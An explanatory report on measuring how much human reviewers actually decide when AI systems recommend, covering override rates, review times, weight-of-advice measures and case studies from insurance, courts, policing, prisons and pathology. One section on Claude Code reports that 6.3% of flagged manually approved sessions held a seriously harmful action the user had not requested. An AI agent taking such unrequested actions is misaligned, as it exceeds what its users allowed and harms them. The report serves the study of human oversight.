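# Measuring How Much Humans Still Decide When AI Recommends

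## What it means for a human to influence an AI-assisted decision

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system proposes an answer to a case, called the recommendation, and a person, called the reviewer, makes or approves the final decision. Courts use such systems when setting bail, hospitals when reading scans, and public authorities when processing benefit claims or immigration files. Reviewers usually have the authority to depart from a recommendation, and some laws require that they have it, but having this authority doesn't mean that they determine the outcome. A reviewer who approves every recommendation unread can leave the same records as one who checks each recommendation and finds it correct, so a decision can be recorded as human even after people have stopped making it.

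Cigna, an American health insurer, is an extreme case. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that its doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's software flagged tests that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. The software, PxDx, applied fixed rules and was not a trained model, but the division of labour is the same as in an AI-assisted decision. Maryland's insurance regulator wrote that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would find it difficult to comply with state law. Cigna told the reporters that their description was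 incorrect. It describes PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests, and says that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

Official assurances that humans make the decisions seldom settle disputes about human influence. At a July 2026 hearing covered in FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs testified that a trained employee, "not AI or automation", decides every disability claim. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, replied that the cutting of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 had made it harder to keep a human in the loop. Both could be right, because her concern was whether the employees who decide have the means to do it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human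 in the loop" for much the same reason, arguing that people use it to imply safety with little examination of what the oversight involves.

### The parts of an assisted decision

An AI-assisted decision on a loan application or benefits claim has five parts. The first two are the case, with its documents, and the AI's recommendation. The third is the information and judgment the reviewer brings, some of which is not in any file, such as the claimant's manner at interview. The fourth is the final decision. The fifth is the true answer, such as whether the claimant was entitled to benefits, or a later outcome that stands in for it, such as whether the borrower repaid.

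Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write *A* for the recommendation, *D* for the final decision and *Y* for the outcome. *D*(1) is the decision a judge would make after seeing the recommendation, and *D*(0) is the decision the judge would make on the same case without it. The judge only ever makes one of these two decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that analysts cannot "backtest" a person on last year's cases, as they can with software.

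The scheme fits systems that give one definite answer per case, but it fits chatbots less well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that a conversation with a language model may have no single point at which the model gives advice, and that the model can shape how the user frames the problem long before the user decides anything.

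### Influence, judgment and value

Arguments about human involvement tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first, influence, is whether the final decision depends on the person. The second, judgment, is whether that dependence follows the facts of the case, or reasons that bear on it. The third, value, is whether that dependence makes the decisions better.

Influencing a decision is different from exercising judgment over it. A reviewer who tosses a coin for each claim and reverses the AI's recommendation on tails changes about half of all outcomes, but nothing about the claimants affects which ones. Another reviewer may study every claim and reach her own conclusion, only to find that a good system has reached the same one. She would have stopped an error, but because there were none, an observer who counts overrides will find no evidence of her review.

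In an invented example, a benefits office has 1,000 claims. An AI system recommends granting half and denying half, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. Four reviewers each decide all 1,000 claims. Reviewer A overrides selected recommendations, most of which are wrong. Reviewer B overrides the same number, chosen at random. Reviewer C accepts every recommendation. Reviewer D ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. All errors and overrides are split evenly between the recommended grants and denials.

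| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 94.0% |
| B | 60 | 6 | 85.2% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| D | 260 | 80 | 80.0% |

Without any reviewer, the system would score 90.0%, the same as C. A and B override the same number of recommendations, but A raises accuracy above the system's and B lowers it. D has the most influence and catches the most errors. His decisions clearly track the facts, since guessing would make him right only half the time. Yet he produces the worst results of the four, because the recommendations he rejects were more accurate than his own judgments. An office that cared only about accuracy would choose C over D. If it prefers D anyway, it must want human judgment for some other reason, and it should know how much accuracy it loses.

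*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they take the AI's answer when it differs from the one they reached alone. The definition excludes cases where the two answers agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. A person can lose payoff by deferring too often or too rarely. They can also lose it by failing to distinguish cases where the AI's answer is better from cases where their own is, which the paper calls discrimination loss.

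People may accept an AI's advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. This can explain two findings from earlier experiments that seem to conflict. People working with an AI often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they deferred too seldom. Yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they deferred too often.

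Agreement between a person and a machine is poor evidence of how much either influenced the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk-scoring tool recommends either cash bail or release on a signature bond, for which the arrestee deposits no money. The judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The judge's decision matched it in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 69.9% when it was not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. In most of the remaining matches, the judge would have made the same decision without the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues make the general point that simple measures of acceptance cannot distinguish reliance from a person's own concurring judgment.

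In the same trial, the machine also had influence without adding value. Its recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions but not the rate of misclassified cases. The Dane County result is in line with findings from other courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Human reviewers can become a formality, as Cigna's doctors seem to have, but we can't assume this happens wherever a system makes recommendations.

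### Rubber-stamping

A reviewer rubber-stamps a recommendation when she would have approved it even if it were wrong. Whether she did so therefore depends on what she would have done in circumstances that may never have arisen. Suppose she grants a claim after the AI recommends granting it. The recommendation determined the outcome if she would have denied the claim on the same documents had the AI recommended denial, but she made the decision herself if she would have granted it either way.

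One such case is little evidence of rubber-stamping, because a sensible reviewer may defer to a system with a good record when a claim could go either way. Evidence of rubber-stamping has to come from a pattern of decisions that includes some wrong recommendations. We can detect it in Reviewer C only because 100 recommendations were wrong and C approved them all. If the system had been right on all 1,000 claims, C's record would match that of the most careful reviewer.

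The definition of rubber-stamping does not depend on effort. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each file but lacks the information that would reveal an error is rubber-stamping, while a specialist who spots the error at a glance is not. So the 1.2 seconds at Cigna are strong evidence of rubber-stamping, especially alongside the testimony about unopened files, but speed alone does not make a review a rubber stamp. Reviewer B overrides some recommendations, and so looks busy, but is no more likely to override a wrong one than a right one, which makes B's approvals worth as little as C's.

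A reviewer's influence also comes in degrees, and it can be stronger for some kinds of errors or recommendations than for others. She may catch a denial addressed to the wrong person but miss every subtle misreading of the rules, or examine recommendations to grant but accept recommendations to deny without checking them. An assessment therefore has to specify which errors she would let pass, not just whether she rubber-stamps.

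### Outcomes that nobody observes

We can call a recommendation wrong only if we know the right answer, and the decision often determines whether we find out. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had decided the past applications, and he wanted to know how an AI system would have done. He could look up whether borrowers repaid when the officers had lent money and the system would have refused. But when the officers had refused and the system would have lent, there was no loan, so he could not tell which of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

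The selective labels problem arises when an outcome can be observed only after one of the possible decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. Statisticians cannot simply ignore the missing outcomes, because the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Decision-makers selected them, sometimes using information they never wrote down.

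Anyone measuring human influence on lending decisions can check only one kind of override against outcomes. If a loan officer lends despite a recommendation to refuse, she will eventually learn whether she was right, because the borrower will repay or default. If she refuses a loan that the system recommended, neither she nor an auditor will ever find out, because there is no loan to repay.

A wrong denial of an insurance or benefit claim tends to surface only if the claimant contests it. ProPublica reports that a physician, Nick van Terheyden, contested Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a company that counted its errors by its lost appeals would be checking a small and unusual fraction of its decisions.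 In the invented office, the right answer to each of the 1,000 claims is known by stipulation, but real offices have to pay to find it out.

### Having the power to override and using it

Institutions that defend an AI-assisted process usually point to the reviewer's power to reject a recommendation. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the department as saying that staff accept or reject each recommendation, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool.

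Privacy International, a campaign group that examined documents about the tool, does not dispute that officials can reject a recommendation. It objects that they must write an explanation when they reject one but not when they accept one. When officials have a heavy backlog, that difference alone could lead them to accept more recommendations. It also leaves less evidence of how they decided. Lawyers for people in immigration detention, quoted when Privacy International complained to the regulator in August 2025, said officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, so an outsider cannot tell whether an official considered the recommendation or accepted it automatically.

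Medicine has the same asymmetry. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) imagines an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. Following the flag may lead to needless treatment. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, and it harms the patient if the tool was right.

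*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says a reviewer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and treats the effort and burden of stepping in as a further condition. The reviewer must first have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates what the paper calls an "illusion of human control". Reviewers can also become less able to catch errors while keeping the same formal power to override. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems that give people direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time, and that this reliance later left people less able to detect even obvious errors.

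A reviewer who never uses the power to override may have been unable to use it, discouraged from using it, or had no occasion to. Telling these apart requires an estimate of what would have been decided under different circumstances, and the available measures differ mainly in the data they use to make that estimate. Override rates and review times require only a decision log. Measures of how far people move towards advice require their opinion from before they saw it. To separate good overrides from bad ones, an auditor needs the right answers, which can be obtained by planting known errors. Experiments that randomise the recommendation or the reviewer require control over the workflow. Formal measures of the human share also need a model of how the decision is made. None of these methods detects a choice someone made earlier when setting the threshold for a denial. The log is a sensible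 place to start because it is cheap and many offices use nothing else.

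## Reading the decision log: override rates and review time

A decision log usually has one row per case, showing the recommendation, the final decision, who made it and when. The override rate is the share of rows in which the final decision differs from the recommendation. The agreement rate is the remainder. Some reviewers can also change part of a recommendation, for example by awarding £350 when the system proposes a payment of £400. An auditor can count these partial changes separately.

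The override rate depends heavily on what the auditor counts. In a log of 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer might accept 900 unchanged, edit 50, reverse 20 and pass 30 to a supervisor. Counting only reversals gives an override rate of 2%. Adding the edits makes it 7%, and adding the escalations as well makes it 10%. Any of the three could be defensible. An edit might only correct the spelling in a letter, or it might change the recommendation itself by halving a payment. An escalation withholds the reviewer's approval, but the supervisor may still accept the recommendation. Anyone comparing two offices, or the same office in two different years, needs to set these rules beforehand and apply them to both.

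### Which cases belong in the log

The override rate depends as much on which cases are counted as on how an override is defined. Reviewer A in the invented benefits office overrides 60 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 6%. If the office also settled 1,000 simple claims automatically and kept them in the same log, A's rate would appear to be 3%, even though A's work had not changed.

Sometimes the parties disagree about which cases involved a recommendation. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers facing lawsuits have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims. In the Cigna records described earlier, the spreadsheet figures were total denials, according to former Cigna doctors who spoke to ProPublica. Calculating an override rate would also require the number of flagged claims that doctors chose to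 pay.

The log should also show whether the reviewer saw the recommendation before entering her own answer. A match between the two can reflect deference only if she did.

Some systems also limit how a reviewer can disagree. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent, and the system weights the answers to assign one of five risk levels, which determines the police protection the woman receives. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the assigned level in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study, before the ministry revised the questionnaire. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thought it was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the log would count this as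 agreement.

Eticas, which audits algorithms and wants the law to require independent audits of systems like this one, concludes that officers were delegating their agency to the system. The 95% figure doesn't prove this by itself. The officers had supplied the answers from which VioGén calculated the level, so the score may already have reflected their view of the case. Eticas also refers at one point to 95% of officers rather than 95% of cases, which is a different claim. A 5% override rate could mean that every officer changes one score in 20, or that one officer in 20 changes every score and the rest change none. An auditor should therefore calculate the rate for each reviewer as well as for the office.

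### Comparing overrides with errors

Even a carefully counted override rate is weak evidence of how well people review. Reviewers A and B both have a rate of 6%, although B chose which recommendations to override at random. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate, or that reviewers would have reached most of the same decisions alone, as the Dane County judge did.

A high override rate doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In their review of research on judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe three studies in which judges frequently overrode risk-assessment tools. One, on sentencing in Virginia, found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but race was associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The reviewers read this as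 a sign that bias may have caused some of the overrides. A judge who overrides a recommendation out of bias has influenced the decision, but has probably made it worse.

The override rate is more informative when an auditor compares it with the system's error rate. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *r* the override rate. If *r* is smaller than *e*, the reviewer must have approved wrong recommendations in at least *e* − *r* of all cases, because she made too few overrides to catch them all. In the invented office, *e* is 10% and *r* is 6% for both A and B, so each must have approved at least 40 wrong recommendations. That is only a minimum, and the actual numbers were 50 for A and 94 for B.

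When *r* is at least *e*, the minimum is zero, which guarantees nothing. A reviewer who overrides exactly 10% of recommendations could have caught every error or none. Reviewer D overrides 26% and still approves 20 wrong ones. Improving this bound requires knowing whether each override was right, which a later section covers.

An office also has to measure the error rate separately from its overrides. If it counts every override as a system error and every approval as a success, *e* will equal *r* by definition, and its reviewers will appear to have caught every error. Someone has to determine the right answers independently for a random sample of cases that includes approvals and covers the same period and the same kinds of cases as the overrides.

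RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, shows how hard this comparison can be. Prison staff enter information about an inmate, the tool assigns a risk level, and about 100 staff called validators confirm or change it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice department official, Jordi Camps, as saying that the validators' level matches the tool's in at least 95% of cases. According to an official 2014 report, the tool had rated 77% of reoffenders medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of non-reoffenders low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. Together, these figures imply that about four in ten ratings did not match what the inmate later did.

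An override rate of 5% or less doesn't prove negligence, even alongside the error figures in the 2014 report. Camps was speaking several years after that report, and the tool had changed in between. Euronews (2024) cites one of its designers, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, as saying that since 2016 the tool has distinguished between types of reoffending, which he believes reduces false classifications. The old error figures are therefore not a sound basis for judging the current version.

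A wrong benefit decision also differs from a risk estimate that events don't bear out. A careful reviewer can often tell from the file whether a claimant meets the rules, but a validator can't look up whether an inmate will reoffend. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, validators who overrode it more often might not have reduced its errors. The relevant error rate is the share of mistakes that a competent reviewer could have detected with the information available, and the 2014 report did not measure that.

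### Approvals in Claude Code

Some recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, which can write code and run commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may reflect a change in method as much as in behaviour.

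Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers. It published the 97% figure while explaining why an automated classifier would replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers, and evidence that people approve by reflex supports that decision. The company says the high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

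As a group, Claude Code's users turn down more than a third of its plans, so a general tendency to agree with the assistant doesn't explain why they refuse permission prompts much less often. Something about the prompts, or when they appear, makes refusal rarer. Users see a plan before the work starts and can give their opinion on it, whereas permission prompts, by Anthropic's account, can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of a task.

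Users may examine plans carefully and commands carelessly, but perfectly attentive users would produce the same figures if 3% of commands and 39% of plans deserved rejection. A user can also reject a plan that contains no mistake because she prefers another way of building the program, whereas a routine command to run a test leaves little room for preference. We would need to know how many of the approved commands were dangerous to choose between these explanations.

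Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval therefore does let some harmful actions through. But Anthropic had selected these sessions because they looked suspicious, so the 6.3% can't be used as the error rate for ordinary prompts. Its experiment with planted dangerous commands, described in a later section, tests users' attention more directly.

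The 97% also excludes commands that Claude Code ran without asking permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. If a user exempts 500 of 1,000 commands and rejects 15 of the other 500, her rejection rate is 3% of prompts but 1.5% of commands. People may therefore have considered a much smaller share of Claude's actions than the approval rate suggests, even if they read every prompt they saw.

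### When disagreement costs more than agreement

Poland's override rate was even lower, and there is unusually good evidence of why. From 2014, its job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks were supposed to have the final say, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. After the constitutional court ruled against the system, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

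Those clerks' 99% agreement rate doesn't seem to reflect confidence in the computer. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mostly to lack of time, and also to clerks' fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *Poland* does not give an error rate for the profiles, so the agreement rate can't show how many wrong ones the clerks accepted.

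The software made disagreeing more work than agreeing, as the British immigration tool IPIC did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how it recorded any change to the automatic classification and how clerks were expected to type a justification for it. If a justification takes ten minutes, a clerk who corrects ten cases adds 100 minutes to her day. She may reasonably save her overrides for the worst errors and let smaller ones pass. Her override rate then reflects the extra work of overriding as well as how often she disagrees. An office could measure this effect by requiring reasons for approvals too, or by dropping the requirement for a trial period, and seeing whether overrides rise.

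Some Polish clerks may have influenced decisions without recording an override. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. Clerks also conducted the interviews used to calculate the score, in which they had to match each applicant's account of the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 set answers. A clerk who knew how the answers affected the result could choose a different one and accept the resulting profile, so the log would show agreement even though the clerk had determined the outcome.

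### Review time and opened files

Many logs also record when a reviewer opened a case, when she decided it and which documents she viewed. These records can rule out some accounts of what she did, although they can't show what she was thinking. If she never opened a medical report that the decision depended on, she didn't check the recommendation against it, unless she had seen the report elsewhere. Opening the report is much weaker evidence that she did check, because people can open documents without reading them.

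Sometimes the volume of decisions is enough to show that a reviewer did not consider each case individually, however fast an expert can read. ProPublica reports that one Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At one minute each, the claims would have taken more than 2,000 hours, but those two months contain only 1,416. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, they would have taken about 40 hours. Cigna had the data to notice this, because it sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

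Average review time can mislead. If a reviewer approves 59 claims in one second each and leaves the sixtieth open over an hour-long lunch, her average is about one minute. An auditor should look at the whole distribution of times and at how they vary with the work. Long files should usually take longer than short ones, and contested cases longer than routine ones. A reviewer who spends five seconds on every file, whether it has two pages or 60, is probably not reading them, unless all the relevant facts fit on the first screen or a colleague has already checked the file. Long times are harder to interpret, because a claim may stay open while the reviewer answers the phone, and reviewers who know that managers track their time can leave cases open.

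An auditor can also compare override rates on busy and quiet days. If the system and the mix of cases stay the same but overrides fall whenever the queue grows, reviewers are probably approving recommendations on busy days that they would have questioned on quiet ones. Eticas cites a 2020 study reporting that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

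## Comparing judgments before and after advice: weight of advice and switching

A decision log records whether a reviewer agreed with a recommendation, but not what she thought before she saw it. Psychologists who study how people take advice from other people capture that initial opinion by asking for two judgments. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The psychologists call this the judge-advisor procedure, where the judge is the person who makes the decision.

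When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between her first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a reviewer estimates that a claimant needs 40 hours of home care a month, the system recommends 60, and the reviewer settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 hours toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75 and the weight on her first estimate is 0.25. A log might still count this as an override because her final figure differs from the recommendation.

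In older experiments the advice came from other people, and participants typically moved only 30–35% of the way towards it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people would move further if the advice came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants who thought the number came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. Since the advice was the same, the label must have caused the difference. But participants learned almost nothing about this algorithm, which averaged earlier guesses, so 0.45 is not a guide to how people treat current AI systems.

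A reviewer who can only grant or deny a claim can't move part of the way toward a recommendation, so the equivalent measure for yes/no decisions is the switch fraction. This is the share of her initial disagreements with the recommendation that end with her adopting it. The switch fraction estimates what Guo and colleagues call the reliance level.

Reviewer A's log in the invented benefits office contains 60 overrides. If she first disagreed with 200 recommendations and kept her own answer in only those 60, her switch fraction is 140 out of 200, or 70%. If she first disagreed with only those 60 and never switched, it is zero. The log would be the same in both cases, even though the system changed 140 of her decisions in the first and none in the second.

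### Where the ratio breaks down

The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes to the estimate produce extreme values. If the reviewer's first estimate is 59 hours, the advice is 60 and her final answer is 57, the weight is −2. That looks like a strong reaction against the advice, but she may only have reread a doctor's letter and taken off two hours.

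Researchers therefore drop cases in which the advice was close to the first estimate, and they have to choose a cutoff. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people how likely couples who had met at speed-dating events were to want a second date, before and after showing them an AI's prediction. They dropped cases in which the first estimate and the prediction differed by less than 15 percentage points, though they had planned a cutoff of five. Telling participants what each couple had actually decided raised the weight of advice at every cutoff the researchers tried. Explaining the AI's predictions had a smaller effect, which depended on the cutoff. An office that drops close cases should say how many it dropped, because its result covers only the larger disagreements between its staff and the AI.

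Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. Ahn and colleagues kept these values and found that telling people the outcomes made both more common. The share of predictions that moved past the advice rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%.

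Many researchers clip weights that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Logg and colleagues replaced anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues allowed values from −5 to 5, because a person who combines advice with her own knowledge may end up more confident than the advice. Two studies could therefore report different averages for the same behaviour. For example, three decisions with weights of −1, 0.5 and 3 average 0.83 under the wider range and 0.5 when clipped to between 0 and 1.

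### What an average can hide

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every reviewer moves halfway from their initial judgment to the system's recommendation, or that half of them copy the recommendation and the other half ignore it. In the second case, a manager who urged everyone to question the system more would be giving half the staff the wrong instruction.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found a mixture of this kind. They recruited more than 1,100 people online for tasks such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm, and asked them to place a slider between two possible answers before and after receiving advice. In their main experiments, participants moved the slider noticeably in 34% to 54.5% of responses, depending on the task and on whether they believed the advice came from an AI or from people. The supposed source affected how often participants moved the slider, but made no statistically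 significant difference to how far they moved it when they did.

They conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use it. A smaller test with 37 dermatologists, who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion, fitted the same pattern, and about 30% of responses moved noticeably. An unchanged response does not always mean the participant ignored the advice, because someone who was already certain and received advice that agreed with her had no room left on the slider. An audit should therefore show the whole distribution of weights for each reviewer and count separately the cases where the first answer already matched the advice.

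Even the method of averaging can change the result. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 participants play city managers who forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice appeared under the name of an employer's system ("enterprise AI"), the participant's own assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. They summarised the same rounds in two ways:

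| Source of advice | Average of participants' weights | Single weight fitted to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Enterprise AI ranks last by the simple average and first by the fitted weight. Neither ranking means much, because the differences between sources are small compared with the uncertainty. The jump from 0.38 to 0.65 is large, though, and it arises because the fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice. If someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and copies advice that is 40 units away, the simple average of their weights is 0.5 and the fitted weight is 0.94. An auditor can use the simple average to learn about the typical case, or the fitted weight if large disagreements matter most.

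### More than one adviser

An employee who receives a recommendation from her office's system may also ask her own AI assistant for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri extend the weight of advice to this situation by treating the final answer as a weighted average of three numbers:

final = *w*₀ × first + *w*₁ × enterprise AI + *w*₂ × personal AI

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In rounds where participants saw both recommendations, the best-fitting weights were 0.35 for their first forecast, 0.37 for the enterprise AI and 0.28 for the personal AI.

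An auditor who doesn't know about the second adviser can badly misjudge how much an employee relies on the first. Suppose an employee with these weights first forecasts 400 and her office's system recommends 500. If her own assistant suggests 600, her final answer is 493, and the ordinary formula gives the office's system a weight of 0.93. If the assistant suggests 300, her final answer is 409 and the weight is 0.09. She relies on the office's system equally both times, but she appears to accept its recommendation almost entirely in the first case and nearly ignore it in the second.

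Recording both recommendations helps only if they differ often enough. If the two systems always gave the same number, any division of the combined 0.65 between them would fit the data equally well. The weights also apply only to advice that people have seen. In another part of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and 19.6% when it had ten and the time limit was shorter. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it, so it had no influence on them, whatever weight they would have given it.

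### Pathologists and an AI that counts tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to professionals. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a real model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

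To avoid values outside the range from 0 to 1, the researchers used a normalised version of the weight of advice:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. When the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice, the result is the same as before, which in the home-care example is 15 / (5 + 15), or 0.75. But a final answer of 70, which goes past the advice, also gives 0.75, and a final answer of 20, which moves away from it, gives 0.33. If the advice equals the first estimate and the reviewer then changes her mind for any reason, the result is 0.5.

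The experts' average was 0.51. Because this version ignores the direction of movement, Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression predicting the second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had one of 0.44, which they interpret as nearly equal influence. Under the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts who were more experienced relied on the AI less, and so did those who were more confident in their first estimates.

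These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Experts who look at the same image two weeks apart often give different answers without any advice, and the normalised weight counts all such movement as reliance. In the regression, the AI's prediction would help forecast an expert's second estimate even if the expert had ignored it, because the prediction and a fresh look at the image both tend to follow the true percentage. A comparison group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from looking again.

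Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of 25%, and in 38 of those the expert had been right at first and the AI was wrong. They report those 38 cases, 7% of the 560, as the automation bias rate. The 560 include every case in which the expert and the AI agreed from the start, so this rate is not a switch fraction.

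More of these switches did harm than good, yet the experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both can be true because a change counts as a switch only if it crosses the 25% line. Experts working alone were less accurate under the countdown, so giving the AI more weight under time pressure may have been sensible.

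### How much weight advice deserves

Studies of advice often treat 0.5 as the ideal weight. This makes sense when the adviser is a randomly chosen peer, who is likely to be about as accurate as the person advised. Logg and colleagues note that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the system are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

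Suppose that neither the person nor the system is biased towards high or low answers, and that their errors are independent. Let *P* be the variance of the person's errors, which here is their average squared size, and let *S* be the variance of the system's. If the final answer gives weight *w* to the advice and 1 − *w* to the first estimate, the variance of its error is

*V*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)²*P* + *w*²*S*

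To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, set its derivative to zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*P* + 2*wS* = 0, and so *w* = *P* / (*P* + *S*)

When the person and the system are equally accurate, *P* equals *S* and the best weight is 0.5. If the person's typical error is 20 and the system's is 10, then *P* is 400, *S* is 100 and the best weight is 0.8. The final answer then has a typical error of about 8.9, lower than either achieves alone. With a weight of 0.5 the typical error is 11.2, so this person would do better to copy the system than to average the two answers. If their accuracies were reversed, the best weight would be 0.2, and a person who moved halfway toward the advice would be deferring too much.

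A reviewer and a system that read the same file are likely to share some errors. If *C* is the covariance of their errors, which measures how far they go wrong together, the best weight becomes

*w* = (*P* − *C*) / (*P* + *S* − 2*C*)

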